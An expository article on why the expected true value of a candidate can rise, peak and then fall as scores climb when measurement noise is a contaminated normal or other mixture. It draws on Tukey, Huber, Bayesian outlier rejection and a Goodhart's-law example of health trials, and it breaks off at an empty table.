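# Why expected true value can rise and then fall as scores climb: contaminated and mixture noise

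## Scores, noise and the contaminated normal distribution

When people choose among candidates by score, they select partly for the quality they care about and partly for measurement error. Statisticians treat the score as the true value plus noise, and usually assume that the noise follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Under that assumption, the expected true value always rises with the score, although high scores tend to overstate the true value. But if most of the noise is normal and a small fraction comes from a much wider distribution, the expected true value can rise with the score, peak and then fall. Statisticians have studied this kind of noise closely since 1960, mostly to learn how to average measurements safely when a few of them are bad.

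### The score model

Suppose a school district wants to know how much each of its teachers adds to what pupils learn. Nobody can observe that quantity directly, so the district takes the average test result of each teacher's class as an estimate. Xie (2026), in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, uses this example to introduce a model that economists also apply to neighbourhoods, managers, banks and police officers. Write V for the true value (the teacher's real contribution), X for the noise (lucky guesses, a cold going round on the day of the test) and S for the score:

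S = V + X

The prior mean is the average of V before anyone has seen a score. We can set it to 0 without loss of generality, so that V measures how far a teacher is above or below the average teacher. V has standard deviation τ. The noise has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and it is independent of V, so luck has the same distribution for good and bad teachers.

Suppose teachers in a district differ with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the results of individual pupils with the same teacher vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging over a class of 25 divides the pupil variation by √25, leaving noise of 2 points in the class average, so τ and σ are both 2 points.

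The same equation appears in discussions of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people select or steer by it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) list it first among four mechanisms behind the law and call it "regressional Goodhart". The metric equals the goal plus normal noise, so anyone who selects for a high metric also selects for high noise. They add that the goal is still higher on average among cases whose metric exceeds a high threshold than it would be without selection. This is correct for normal noise, where the expected goal is lower than a high metric but still rises with it.

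The size of the discount follows from the expected-value curve m(s), the average true value of all candidates whose score is exactly s. Let both V and X be normal. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value v, once the score s is known, is proportional to

exp(−v²/2τ²) · exp(−(s − v)²/2σ²)

The first factor reflects how common such teachers are, the second how much luck it would take to turn v into s. The exponent is quadratic in v, so the result is again a normal density, and completing the square gives its centre:

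m(s) = s · τ²/(τ² + σ²)

This is a straight line through the origin. Engineers know it as the best estimate of a normal signal in normal noise, and *Bayesian Estimation of a Gaussian source in Middleton's Class-A Impulsive Noise* (Banelli, 2011) writes it in this form. When τ = σ, the slope is one half, so a teacher whose class comes out 6 points above average has an expected contribution of 3 points, and one whose class comes out 12 points above has an expected contribution of 6. Classes of 100 would cut the noise to 1 point and raise the slope to four fifths. The remaining uncertainty about an individual teacher is the same at every score, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points in the district with classes of 25. The district can therefore rank its teachers by score, because a higher score always means a higher expected true value.

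All of this depends on the shape of the noise. Xie calls the assumption of normal errors restrictive but standard. It has some justification for a class average, because sums of many small independent influences tend towards the normal distribution. That justification fails if the marking machine used the wrong answer key for the whole class.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability of a value above x, as x grows large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that for every λ > 0, the ratio of the tail to e^(−λx) grows without bound. A distribution is light-tailed if its tail stays below some multiple of a falling exponential.

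The normal distribution is light-tailed. The probability of a draw more than 5 standard deviations above the mean is about 3 in 10 million, and beyond 10 standard deviations it is below 1 in 10²³. The Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + x²)), also looks like a bell, though a somewhat pointed one, but its tails are much heavier. The probability of a draw above 5 is 6.3 per cent, and doubling the distance to 10 only about halves it, to 3.2 per cent. So much of the probability lies far out that the Cauchy distribution has neither a mean nor a variance.

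The district's ranking is safe when the noise is independent of the true value and has a log-concave density, because the expected true value then never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of the true values. A density is log-concave if the graph of its logarithm never bends upward, as with the normal, uniform and Laplace (two-sided exponential) densities.

A heavy-tailed density cannot be log-concave, because the tail of a log-concave density falls at least as fast as some exponential. But a light-tailed density can also fail to be log-concave, as the contaminated normal distribution does for some parameter values.

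### Tukey's contaminated normal

The American statistician John Tukey made this distribution standard in a 1960 paper called *A survey of sampling from contaminated distributions*. In the notation used here the noise is

(1 − ε) N(0, σ²) + ε N(0, k²σ²)

where N(0, σ²) stands for a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². With probability 1 − ε the noise comes from the core, the narrow normal distribution of standard deviation σ. With probability ε, the mixture weight, it comes from the contaminant, which is k times as wide. The plus sign joins two densities, and each candidate receives noise from one component only. Adding a core error and a wide error to every score would be quite different: the total would again be normal, merely with a larger variance, and the expected-value curve would stay straight.

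In *Contaminated Distributions*, Salsburg calls data contaminated when some come from the situation under study and some from an irrelevant one. He describes how the US Navy tested an optical rangefinder during the Second World War by mounting it on a tower and anchoring a ship at a known distance, so that the error of each reading could be calculated. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, lists typical sources of gross errors: measurement blunders, misplaced decimal points, copying mistakes, and accidentally measuring a member of another population.

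The astronomer Simon Newcomb mixed normal distributions of different widths in 1886, long before Tukey did, as Huber (2002) points out in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*. Tukey's colleague Charles Winsor had taught him to distrust extreme observations. The usual measure of spread, the standard deviation, squares every deviation and so gives the extreme ones the greatest weight. When Tukey raised this in conversation, other statisticians disagreed sharply. According to Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, he began the work on contaminated distributions to gather facts that might settle the matter.

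Around 1920 Ronald Fisher argued against the astronomer Arthur Eddington that the standard deviation was a better measure of spread than the mean deviation, the average absolute distance from the centre. Fisher was right for exactly normal data, where the mean deviation has an efficiency of 88 per cent, meaning that it needs 100 observations to match what the standard deviation achieves with 88. Tukey asked what happens to that advantage when some of the data come from a normal distribution three times as wide. A very small share of such draws removes it. Sources disagree about the break-even point printed in Tukey's paper. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, and Stigler (2010) report it as 0.8 per cent contamination, while Kafadar gives 1.8 per cent. The correct value is smaller than either. Huber later calculated 0.18 per cent, and Gerstenberger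 and Vogel obtain 0.175 per cent, so two wide draws in a thousand are enough to make the mean deviation the more efficient measure.

The figures in Gerstenberger and Vogel's paper also show how this can go unnoticed. At 0.8 per cent contamination, the distribution's standard deviation is only 3 per cent larger than the core's, yet the variance of a large-sample estimate of that standard deviation, in standardised units, rises from 0.50 to 0.89. Even the ordinary average loses efficiency once contamination is common. Hampel puts its efficiency at about 70 per cent when ε = 0.1 and k = 3. Tukey concluded that the practical danger lay in "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality", since gross non-normality is easy to see.

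Huber himself had widened the model in the 1960s. He kept the normal core and the known fraction ε but let the contaminant be any distribution H at all:

(1 − ε) N(0, σ²) + ε H

This is the gross-error model. Tukey's mixture is the case in which H is a wide normal. Leaving H unspecified is useful when nobody knows how the gross errors are distributed. It also let Huber search for the least favourable contaminant, the H that most harms the best available estimate of the centre. He was surprised to find that the resulting noise has tails that are only exponential. That noise is log-concave, so it can never make the expected-value curve fall, which makes this contaminant tolerable for ranking candidates even though it is the worst one for averaging measurements.

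A more basic difference between the two tasks is how they treat extreme observations. The robust methods that grew out of Tukey's and Huber's work limit the influence of these observations by trimming them or pulling them toward the rest of the data, while a person who hires the top scorer keeps only the most extreme one.

### How little the bulk reveals

The variance of the mixture is the weighted average of the two variances. For 10 per cent contamination with a threefold width,

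0.9 · σ² + 0.1 · 9σ² = 1.8σ²

The wide component produces one draw in ten but accounts for half of the total variance. The standard deviation of the noise is √1.8, or about 1.34 times that of the core. An analyst who already knew σ would see this as a clear warning, but one with only the data has no uncontaminated σ for comparison. The middle of the data is little help, because the range that holds the central half of the draws is only about 8 per cent wider than it would be without contamination. *Robust Statistics*, a worked exercise on the same mixture, also finds this range much less sensitive to the wide component than the standard deviation is.

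The table sets out where the contaminated draws lie, computed from the normal distribution for ε = 0.1 and k = 3.

| Size of the noise, either sign | Share of draws, core alone | Share of draws, mixture | Contaminated part of the mixture's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below σ | 68.3% | 64.1% | 4% |
| σ to 2σ | 27.2% | 26.8% | 9% |
| 2σ to 3σ | 4.3% | 5.7% | 33% |
| Above 3σ | 0.3% | 3.4% | 93% |

More than nine draws in ten fall within 2σ, where the mixture looks much like a plain normal distribution. Half of the contaminated draws also fall there, because a wide distribution still produces many small errors, and these do no harm. Beyond 3σ, contaminated draws outnumber clean ones by thirteen to one. Contamination is even harder to detect at smaller mixture weights. Gerstenberger and Vogel, citing Tukey, report that a sample with 0.8 per cent contamination is virtually impossible to tell from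 a normal one.

Log-concavity fails in the same region. The logarithm of a normal density is a parabola. The logarithm of the mixture follows the core's steep parabola near the centre and the contaminant's shallow parabola far out, and it bends upward between them, around 2.7σ in this example. The guarantee that m(s) never falls therefore no longer holds, even though everything an analyst would normally check looks fine.

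### Three kinds of contaminant

What happens at still higher scores depends on the far tail of the contaminant.

A normal contaminant has a normal tail. At very large noise values the core contributes practically nothing, and the mixture's density is close to that of a normal distribution with standard deviation kσ, scaled down by ε. The mixture is therefore light-tailed by the definition given earlier, although statisticians, including Gerstenberger and Vogel, often call such a contaminant heavy-tailed, as it is relative to the core. Because the tail is normal, the expected-value curve approaches a second straight line at very high scores, with slope τ²/(τ² + k²σ²). This slope is positive (one tenth when τ = σ and k = 3), so the curve must eventually rise again, even if it has fallen before.

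The contaminant can also be a distribution whose tail falls as a power of x, such as the Cauchy or the Pareto. Economists use the Pareto distribution for large incomes, and its probability of exceeding x is (x₀/x)^α above some starting point x₀. A small mixture weight makes such a tail thinner by a constant factor but doesn't change its shape. At 10σ, 10 per cent of a normal contaminant with k = 3 has a similar effect to 0.1 per cent of a Cauchy contaminant whose scale equals σ. Noise exceeds that level with a probability of about 4 in 100,000 in the first case and 3 in 100,000 in the second. At 30σ the probability is below 1 in 10²⁴ with the normal contaminant but still 1 in 100,000 with the Cauchy. In an example that goes back to Tukey, only one draw in ten billion is Cauchy. Averages from any sample of realistic size behave as though the noise were normal, even though the distribution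 has no mean. With normally distributed true values, a heavy tail like this brings the expected-value curve back to the prior mean and keeps it there. A normal contaminant does so only in the limit as its width grows without bound.

The noise may also vary in width across a continuous range, with no sharp line between clean and contaminated. Each candidate's noise is then a standard normal draw multiplied by a random width. Tukey and his colleagues built a large study of estimators on this idea at Princeton in 1970 and 1971. As Kafadar explains, they divided a normal variable by an independent positive one. A constant divisor gives the normal distribution, a divisor with two possible values gives the contaminated normal, and the absolute value of another normal variable gives the Cauchy. Student's t distribution belongs to the same family. For large x, the probability of an error larger than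 x falls as a power of x, with the number of degrees of freedom as the exponent, so large errors are more common when there are few degrees of freedom. Hampel cites an analysis by the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys in which 5 to 9 degrees of freedom suited the errors of careful observers. If the widths are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed, the noise is also heavy-tailed, though less so than Student's t, and its variance and all higher moments are finite.

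Radio engineers have a version of their own. In the Class A model of David Middleton, a receiver picks up a constant thermal background plus interference from a random number m of outside sources. The number follows a Poisson distribution with mean A, and given m the noise is normal with variance

σₜ² + m · σ_I²/A

where σₜ² is the power of the background and σ_I² the average power of the interference. Strictly this is a ladder of separate widths, one for each m, and Banelli uses it to work out the best estimate of a normal signal. When A is large, many sources overlap and the noise approaches a plain normal distribution. When A is small, the receiver mostly hears no source and occasionally one, which is very nearly Tukey's model. Taking A = 0.1 and a background 1.25 times as strong as the average interference, for instance, gives no source 90.5 per cent of the time and one source 9 per cent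 of the time, with a width exactly three times that of the background.

Class A noise has a light tail, even though its widths have no upper limit. The Poisson probabilities shrink so quickly with m that the average of e^(λX) is finite for every λ, which rules out a heavy tail. The normal contaminant also has a light tail, while the log-normal and Student's t families have heavy tails, as the Cauchy does. Whether a mixture of widths produces a heavy tail depends on how quickly the large widths become rare.

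### Other distributions that look the same

Mixture noise is easy to confuse with noise that is heavy-tailed throughout. The practical difference is whether the large errors have a separate cause that someone could find and remove. In a two-component mixture, each score's noise comes from one component or the other. For example, some classes may have been graded with the wrong answer key, and a district that suspects a particular score can check. If every candidate's noise comes from the same Student's t distribution, there is no such cause to look for. The mathematical distinction is less sharp, because Student's t is itself a mixture of normal distributions, and noise of either kind can make expected true value fall as scores rise.

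A mixture in the true values has the opposite effect on the curve. Suppose the noise is normal but one teacher in ten comes from a group whose real contributions have three times the standard deviation. Very high scores then come mostly from that group, where a high score mostly reflects a real contribution, so the curve gets steeper. With τ = σ for the ordinary teachers, its slope rises from near one half towards nine tenths.

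With k = 3 and τ = σ in both, the district with 10 per cent contaminated noise and the district with 10 per cent unusually variable teachers have exactly the same distribution of scores, because the distribution of V + X is the same whichever term is the wide one. Both distributions are a mixture of 90 per cent N(0, 2σ²) and 10 per cent N(0, 10σ²). An official therefore cannot tell from the scores alone which district she is in, however many scores she has. Yet at a score of 10σ, the expected true value is about σ in the first district and about 9σ in the second.

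She needs to learn about the noise from another source. Xie's analysis recovers the whole distribution of true values from the scores, but only because it assumes that the distribution of the errors is known. He notes that this assumption can be relaxed if the same units are measured repeatedly. For the district, a repeated measurement would mean giving a second test to a second class for each teacher. Exceptional teachers will tend to score far above average again, while most of those whose first papers were graded with the wrong answer key will score close to their colleagues.

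## Why expected true value rises and then falls

A district that gives each class only one test has to judge from the score itself whether the marking machine used the wrong answer key. There is little reason to suspect an error when a class average is ordinary, but much more when it is far above all the others. Past a certain score, the added suspicion from an extra point can outweigh the added evidence of the teacher's contribution, and the expected true value starts to fall.

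### Two lines and the probability that joins them

Imagine first that an official has a list of the classes with faulty marking, so that she can treat them as a separate group. Within each group both the true values and the noise are normal, which gives each group a straight line of its own. The slopes are

b₀ = τ²/(τ² + σ²) for clean scores

b₁ = τ²/(τ² + k²σ²) for contaminated scores

When τ = σ and k = 3, b₀ is one half and b₁ is one tenth. Both lines rise, so within either group a higher score still means a higher expected true value.

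Without the list she has to average the two lines. The weight on the second line is the contamination probability p(s), the probability that a score of s came with contaminated noise:

m(s) = s · [(1 − p)·b₀ + p·b₁]

Bayes' rule supplies p. Clean scores follow a normal distribution with variance τ² + σ², and contaminated scores follow one with variance τ² + k²σ². The odds of contamination, once the official has seen s, are the prior odds times the ratio of the two densities at s:

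p/(1 − p) = [ε/(1 − ε)] · R^(−1/2) · exp(c·s²/2)

R is the variance ratio (τ² + k²σ²)/(τ² + σ²), and c is 1/(τ² + σ²) − 1/(τ² + k²σ²). The factor R^(−1/2) is below 1 because a wide distribution is lower in the middle than a narrow one, so a score near the average is evidence of a clean measurement. The exponential contains the square of the score, so the odds climb very quickly once they start to rise.

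In the district with 10 per cent contamination, k = 3 and τ = σ = 2 points, an average class result lowers the probability that the answer key was wrong from 10 per cent to 5. The probability is 23 per cent at 6 points above average, 55 per cent at 8 points and more than 98 per cent at 12 points. Under purely normal noise, the teachers at 6 and 12 points had expected contributions of 3 and 6 points. With contamination, their expected contributions are 2.4 and 1.3 points, so the teacher with the lower score now has the higher expected contribution.

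The slope of the curve separates the two effects:

m′(s) = [(1 − p)·b₀ + p·b₁] − (b₀ − b₁)·c·s²·p(1 − p)

The first term is what another point would add to the estimate if the official's trust in the measurement stayed the same. The second is the loss from her declining trust. Near the average this loss is tiny because s² is tiny. At very high scores it is tiny again because p is so close to 1 that she has almost no trust left to lose. In between, the loss is large because p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of one quarter when s² is already large. The loss grows with s because it applies to the whole estimate and not just to the last point, so the same drop in trust lowers the estimate more at 8 points above average than at 2.

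### Two thousand health trials

Eric Neyman gives an example in which expected true value rises and then falls as scores climb, and the essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* treats the same dynamic more generally. In Neyman's example, a government programme runs 2,000 randomised trials of health interventions. The interventions' true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In half of the trials, the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The other half have smaller samples, so their noise has a standard deviation of 3. Readers of the published results know about this split but can't tell which trials belong to which half.

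In the notation used here, τ = σ = 1, k = 3 and ε = ½. Scores from quiet trials have variance 2 and scores from noisy trials have variance 10, so R = 5 and c = 0.4. The formulas become

p/(1 − p) = 0.447 · exp(0.2·s²)

m(s) = s · (0.5 − 0.4p)

The table gives the results, with the two terms of the slope in the last columns.

| Score | Probability of a noisy trial | Expected quality | Gain per extra point at constant trust | Loss from declining trust |
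|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.36 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.160 |
| 2.6 | 63% | 0.64 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.62 | 0.208 | 0.284 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.53 | 0.133 | 0.196 |
| 4.5 | 96% | 0.52 | 0.115 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.60 | 0.101 | 0.010 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.000 |

Expected quality peaks at 0.64 for a score near 2.6, drops to 0.52 near 4.5 and then climbs again, returning to 0.64 at a score of about 6.4. About 11 per cent of all trials score between 2.6 and 6.4, and the interventions they test have a lower expected quality than one that scored 2.6. Another 1 per cent score above 6.4. The highest score in the whole programme is likely to be around 10, which corresponds to an expected quality of 1, a level that roughly one intervention in six exceeds.

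The dip exists only because the reader doesn't know which trials were noisy. The best of the thousand quiet trials typically scores about 4.6. A reader who knew it was quiet would expect a quality of 2.3, while one who didn't know would expect 0.52.

The later rise follows from the weighted average. Since p lies between 0 and 1, m(s) lies between the lines b₀·s and b₁·s for positive scores, and the lower line keeps rising. How much this matters depends on the lower line's slope. Neyman also tried a noise of 10 instead of 3, which makes b₁ only 1/101. By the same formula, expected quality then peaks at about 0.77 and drops to 0.06 near a score of 6. It would return to 0.77 only at a score of about 78, which is nearly eight standard deviations out even for the noisy trials, so in practice the curve never recovers.

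### Noise without a widest level

The widths of real trials take more than two values, so in a second version of the example Neyman gave each trial its own width, drawn from a log-normal distribution. Most widths fall between 1 and 3, a few are smaller and a few are much larger. Expected quality now peaks at 0.57 for a score of about 2.8, then keeps falling as scores climb further. The top quarter of interventions begins at a quality of 0.67, so no trial result can raise an intervention's expected quality to that level.

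For noise that mixes normal distributions of any number of widths w, the curve is

m(s) = τ² · s · E[1/(τ² + w²) | s]

where E[ · | s] stands for the average over the widths that remain plausible once the score is known. With widths of 1 and 3 only, a score of 20 is hard to explain by noise, and the best available explanation still attributes a tenth of it to quality. With log-normal widths a wider one is always available. The width that best explains a score grows almost in proportion to the score, so the average of 1/(τ² + w²) shrinks roughly as 1/s², and m(s) roughly as 1/s.

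Unlimited widths do not guarantee this decline. In Middleton's Class A noise, a model used in radio engineering, large widths are so rare that the variance w² that best explains a score s grows slightly more slowly than s. The ratio s/w² therefore gradually rises, and expected true value eventually grows without limit, though extremely slowly.

### Reading the curve from the distribution of scores

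A shorter route to the curve requires no knowledge of the widths. Let f be the density of the scores, φ the normal density of the true values and h the density of the noise. A score s can arise from any noise value x together with a true value of s − x, so

f(s) = ∫ φ(s − x) h(x) dx

The slope of a normal density is a multiple of the density itself: φ′(v) = −(v/τ²)·φ(v). Differentiating the integral therefore gives

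f′(s) = −(1/τ²) ∫ (s − x) φ(s − x) h(x) dx

Since s − x is the true value, the integral on the right is the average true value at score s multiplied by f(s), or m(s)·f(s). Dividing by f(s) gives the log-density formula:

m(s) = −τ² · d/ds log f(s)

The true values have to be normal, but the noise can have any distribution as long as it is independent of them. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2026) starts from an equivalent result, Tweedie's formula, which gives the expected size of the component that need not be normal, here the noise. Subtracting that from s gives the formula above.

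The estimator that Banelli derived for a normal signal in any mixture of normal noises provides a check. If component i has weight βᵢ and the scores it produces have variance Bᵢ, his result reads

m(s) = τ² · s · [Σ βᵢ Bᵢ^(−3/2) exp(−s²/2Bᵢ)] / [Σ βᵢ Bᵢ^(−1/2) exp(−s²/2Bᵢ)]

Banelli derived this expression through Fourier transforms, but it also follows in one step from the log-density formula. Differentiating a normal density of variance Bᵢ multiplies it by −s/Bᵢ, so Bᵢ has the power −1/2 in the denominator and −3/2 in the numerator. With two components, the expression is again the weighted average of two lines, and it gives 0.62 for a score of 3 in Neyman's trials, as in the table. When the wide noise is rare and strong, Banelli's curves closely resemble those of a simple device that clips or blanks large readings.

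A second differentiation shows where the curve falls:

m′(s) = −τ² · d²/ds² log f(s)

Expected true value falls exactly where f is log-convex, that is, where the graph of log f bends upward. Cunningham notes the same equivalence. In a histogram of scores with a logarithmic vertical axis, m(s) is τ² times the steepness of the downward slope at s. Clean normal scores form a parabola, which keeps getting steeper. Where the contaminant takes over from the core, the slope becomes gentler for a while, so m(s) falls. In Neyman's example, this happens between scores of 2.6 and 4.5.

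The condition concerns the distribution of the scores, so contaminated noise does not always make expected true value fall. If true contributions in the district with 10 per cent contamination varied three times as much as the core noise, the log density of the noise would still bend upward around 2.7σ. But the spread of the true values would smooth out that bend in the distribution of the scores, and the expected-value curve would flatten without turning down.

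The same calculation links the fall to uncertainty. The second derivative of log f depends on how widely the true value can still vary once the score is known, and the slope can also take the form

m′(s) = 1 − Var(V | s)/τ²

where Var(V | s) is that remaining variance. The curve therefore falls exactly where a score leaves the reader more uncertain about the true value than before. With purely normal noise this cannot happen, because every score reduces the uncertainty by the same amount. In Neyman's example, before the trial the standard deviation of quality is 1, but after a score of 3 it is 1.04. Such a score could mean a quiet trial of an intervention with a quality of about 1.5, or a noisy trial of one with a quality of about 0.3, and the reader doesn't know which.

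These formulas also explain why the two districts with identical scores require opposite judgements. In the first district, the true values are normal and the noise is contaminated, so the log-density formula applies directly. In the second, the noise is normal and the true values follow the mixture, so Tweedie's formula gives the expected true value as s + σ²·d/ds log f(s). Because both districts have the same f and τ = σ, the two expected values add up to s at every score.

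In the second district the curve can never fall. With normal noise, f is an average of normal densities with variance σ², centred on different true values. The logarithm of such an average never bends downward more sharply than the logarithm of a single normal density, whose second derivative is −1/σ². Cunningham lists a case in which the curve would fall, where the second derivative of log f is below −1/σ², but no distribution of scores with normal noise meets that condition.

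### What happens at very high scores

For a contaminant with a power-law tail, the density of the scores far out is close to C·s^(−α−1) for some constant C. Its logarithm is log C − (α + 1)·log s, and the log-density formula gives

m(s) ≈ τ²(α + 1)/s

At high scores, expected true value falls back toward the prior mean of 0 in inverse proportion to the score s. For a Cauchy contaminant, which has α = 1, it is about 2τ²/s. For a Student's t contaminant with ν degrees of freedom, it is about (ν + 1)τ²/s.

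The mixture weight ε is part of the constant C, so differentiation removes it. Rarer contamination therefore makes the decline start at a higher score but does not make it gentler. In Tukey's example, one draw in ten billion is Cauchy. If τ, σ and the scale of the Cauchy all equal 1, expected true value rises to about 4.6 at a score of 10 and falls to 0.17 at a score of 12. Scores that high are far too rare for anyone to observe this drop.

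*Approximate Behavior of the Posterior Distribution for a Large Observation* (Meeden and Isaacson, 1977) covers a class of problems that includes normal noise around an unknown quantity whose prior has unlimited range. It shows that, under some additional assumptions, the posterior distribution (the updated belief about the quantity) after a very large observation is approximately normal around its most probable value. The result applies here with the roles of true value and noise exchanged, provided that the noise distribution meets those assumptions. The most probable noise value is then below the score by about τ²(α + 1)/s, which is the expected true value found above.

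Sivia's *Dealing with Duff Data* considers noise whose width has no upper limit and whose tails fall only as 1/x. This would make m(s) about τ²/s. A density with such tails has infinite total probability, so it can only be an approximation that holds up to some very large width. Beyond that width, the tails would be normal and m(s) would rise again.

The table collects the possibilities for normal true values.

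| Noise far out | Expected true value at very high scores |
|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation kσ | Rises along a line of slope τ²/(τ² + k²σ²) |
| Class A | Rises without limit, but more slowly than any straight line |
| Exponential, density proportional to e^(−x/b) | Levels off at τ²/b |
| Normal with log-normal widths | Falls to 0, roughly as (log s)/s |
| Power law, density proportional to x^(−α−1) | Falls to 0 as τ²(α + 1)/s |

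Exponential tails mark the boundary. Huber's least favourable noise has them, which is why it flattens the curve without bending it down.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* finds the same boundary for true values that need not be normal, and for all candidates above a threshold instead of those at one exact score. If the noise is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and true values have a clearly thinner tail, expected true value returns to the prior mean as the threshold rises. If the noise has a tail thinner than any exponential and true values have no upper limit, expected true value grows without limit.

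The essay explains the difference by identifying the most likely way to reach a high total. In a normal tail, each further step out reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so a high score most likely combines a fairly high true value with fairly high noise. In a heavy tail, each further step reduces the probability by a smaller factor than the last, so almost all of a high score most likely comes from noise, and the true value can remain ordinary.

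### Rejecting outliers by Bayes' rule

Statisticians came across this behaviour long before anyone applied it to selection, while working out what to do with outliers. A common answer was to delete them by some rule of thumb. In 1961 Bruno de Finetti gave the question a Bayesian treatment in the simplest case, a single observation of one unknown quantity. Someone who believes that the noise has heavy tails will discount an extreme observation just by applying Bayes' rule, without a separate rule for deleting data. Sivia concludes more generally that anyone who detects an outlier has learned that the model was inadequate.

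Normal noise never leads to rejection of the score. If τ = σ = 1 and the score is 12, the posterior has mean 6 and standard deviation 0.71. The prior mean and the score are each more than eight posterior standard deviations from 6, so the posterior is concentrated around a value that neither the prior nor the score supports.

Philip Dawid worked out general conditions in 1973 for a single observation whose noise distribution is known. Let g be the prior density of the true value. After a score of s, the posterior density of v is proportional to

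g(v) · h(s − v)/h(s)

Suppose that the ratio h(s − v)/h(s) tends to 1 for every fixed v as s grows, and that the prior's tail is thin enough that true values near s contribute nothing in the limit. Then the whole posterior distribution, not only its mean, returns to the prior, so a sufficiently extreme score leaves an observer close to the beliefs she started with. For a power-law tail, the ratio is about 1 + (α + 1)·v/s, which slightly favours positive true values and again gives an average of τ²(α + 1)/s. For normal noise, the ratio contains the factor exp(s·v/σ²), which grows without bound as s grows for any positive v.

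Expected true value at extreme scores depends on whether the true values or the noise have the heavier tail. If the true values do and the noise is normal, an extreme score overrides the prior. Cunningham gives an example from online experiments that compare two versions of a product. A measured improvement of 2 per cent, with a margin of 1, is persuasive, while an improvement of 50 per cent with the same margin suggests that somebody misconfigured the experiment. The doubt comes from mistakes in running the experiment, which Cunningham judges to have a heavier tail than true effects. With sampling error alone, the 50 per cent would be believable, because sampling error is close to normal and true effects have a heavier tail.

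When the true value and the noise both have heavy tails, the posterior after an extreme score can have two peaks, one where the true value is extreme and one where the noise is. The score is unlikely to come from moderate amounts of both. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews this and related cases as conflicts between sources of information.

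Anthony O'Hagan extended the theory to samples in 1979. If several observations measure the same quantity and one moves far from the rest, then under suitably heavy-tailed noise the posterior approaches the one the remaining observations would give alone. A district that tested a teacher five times, once with the wrong answer key, would in effect rely on the other four results.

Tukey's contaminated normal discounts outliers heavily over a middle range of scores, but their influence grows again beyond that range because the final slope b₁ is positive. It therefore does not reject outliers in the strict sense.

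In 1990 O'Hagan proposed measuring the weight of a tail by a number he called credence. For Student's t, credence equals the degrees of freedom plus one, the same α + 1 that governs the return to the prior mean. When two groups of observations conflict, the estimate follows the group with the larger total credence. A normal prior's tail is too thin to have a finite credence, so if t-distributed measurements agree on a sufficiently extreme value, the estimate will follow the prior, however many measurements there are. A district that obtained several independent measurements agreeing on such a value would have better reason to doubt that teachers' contributions are normally distributed than to dismiss every test.

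The theory is most complete for location parameters, which shift a distribution without changing its width. The true value in the score model is a location parameter. O'Hagan and Pericchi also cover models with many location parameters or an unknown scale, but they warn that the results are far from covering the complex models used in everyday Bayesian practice. When the scale is unknown, a rejected observation can keep some influence even in the limit.

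## Where the peak lies and how the mixture weight moves it

In the district with 10 per cent contamination, a teacher's expected contribution peaks at 2.5 points when the class scores 6.6 points above average. It then falls to a low of 1.3 points at a score of 11.7 and does not return to 2.5 until a score of about 25. The peak and the low are where the slope of the expected-value curve is zero. If the contaminant is normal and scores are in suitable units, their positions depend only on the mixture weight ε and the variance ratio R.

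### The peak equation

The suitable unit is the standard deviation of the clean scores, so let z = s/√(τ² + σ²). In the district one unit of z is 2.83 points. Since b₁ = b₀/R, the expected-value curve is

m(s) = b₀ · s · [1 − (1 − 1/R)·p]

and the odds of contamination, Ω = p/(1 − p), are

Ω = [ε/(1 − ε)] · R^(−1/2) · exp(½(1 − 1/R)·z²)

Differentiating m(s) and setting the result to zero gives the peak equation:

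(1 − p)·[p·z²·(1 − 1/R) − 1] = 1/(R − 1)

The spreads τ and σ and the width k affect the peak's z only through R. Two districts with the same ε and R therefore have their peaks at the same z, even if one grades out of 20 and the other out of 500.

The equation has either two solutions at positive scores or none, apart from the borderline case where two solutions merge. To see why, rewrite it in terms of the odds:

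(1 − 1/R)²·z² = 1 + 1/R + 1/Ω + Ω/R

The formula for the odds also gives (1 − 1/R)·z² = 2 ln Ω + ln R + 2 ln((1 − ε)/ε), so the left side of the rewritten equation is a straight line when plotted against ln Ω. The right side is a curve that bends upward everywhere, and a straight line can cross such a curve at most twice. The lower crossing is the peak, and the upper one is the trough, where expected true value stops falling and begins its slow climb along the contaminated line. If the straight line stays below the curve, expected true value rises at every score.

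At the peak and the trough of the expected true value, the log density of the scores has an inflection point, and the variance of the true value given the score equals its prior variance, τ².

In an example used again below, τ = σ = 1, k = 10 and ε = 1 per cent. The peak is at a score of 4.29, where a clean candidate has an expected true value of 2.14 and a contaminated one 0.04. Uncertainty within the two groups contributes 0.56 to the variance that remains once the score is known, and uncertainty about which group the candidate belongs to contributes 0.44. At the peak the two parts add up to 1, the prior variance.

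*A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise* (Dytso, Poor and Shamai, 2021) shows that for a quantity observed in normal noise, each derivative of the expected value is proportional to a cumulant, a measure of the shape of the remaining uncertainty. In the score model, the second derivative of m(s) therefore has the same sign as the skewness of the true value. At the peak, the distribution of the true value is skewed towards low values, because the candidate is probably good but might be an ordinary one with a bad measurement. At the trough, it is skewed towards high values, because the true value is almost certainly ordinary but there is a small chance that the score was clean.

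### When the curve falls at all

Lowering ε raises the straight line in the argument above and leaves the other curve where it is. For any R above 1, a small enough mixture weight therefore makes expected true value fall somewhere. The borderline case, in which the line just touches the curve, occurs at odds of

Ω = R − 1 + √(R² − R + 1)

Putting these odds into the peak equation gives the smallest R that produces a fall for each mixture weight.

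| Mixture weight | R must exceed | Equivalent k when τ = σ | Position of the flat spot at that R, in units of z |
|---|---|---|---|
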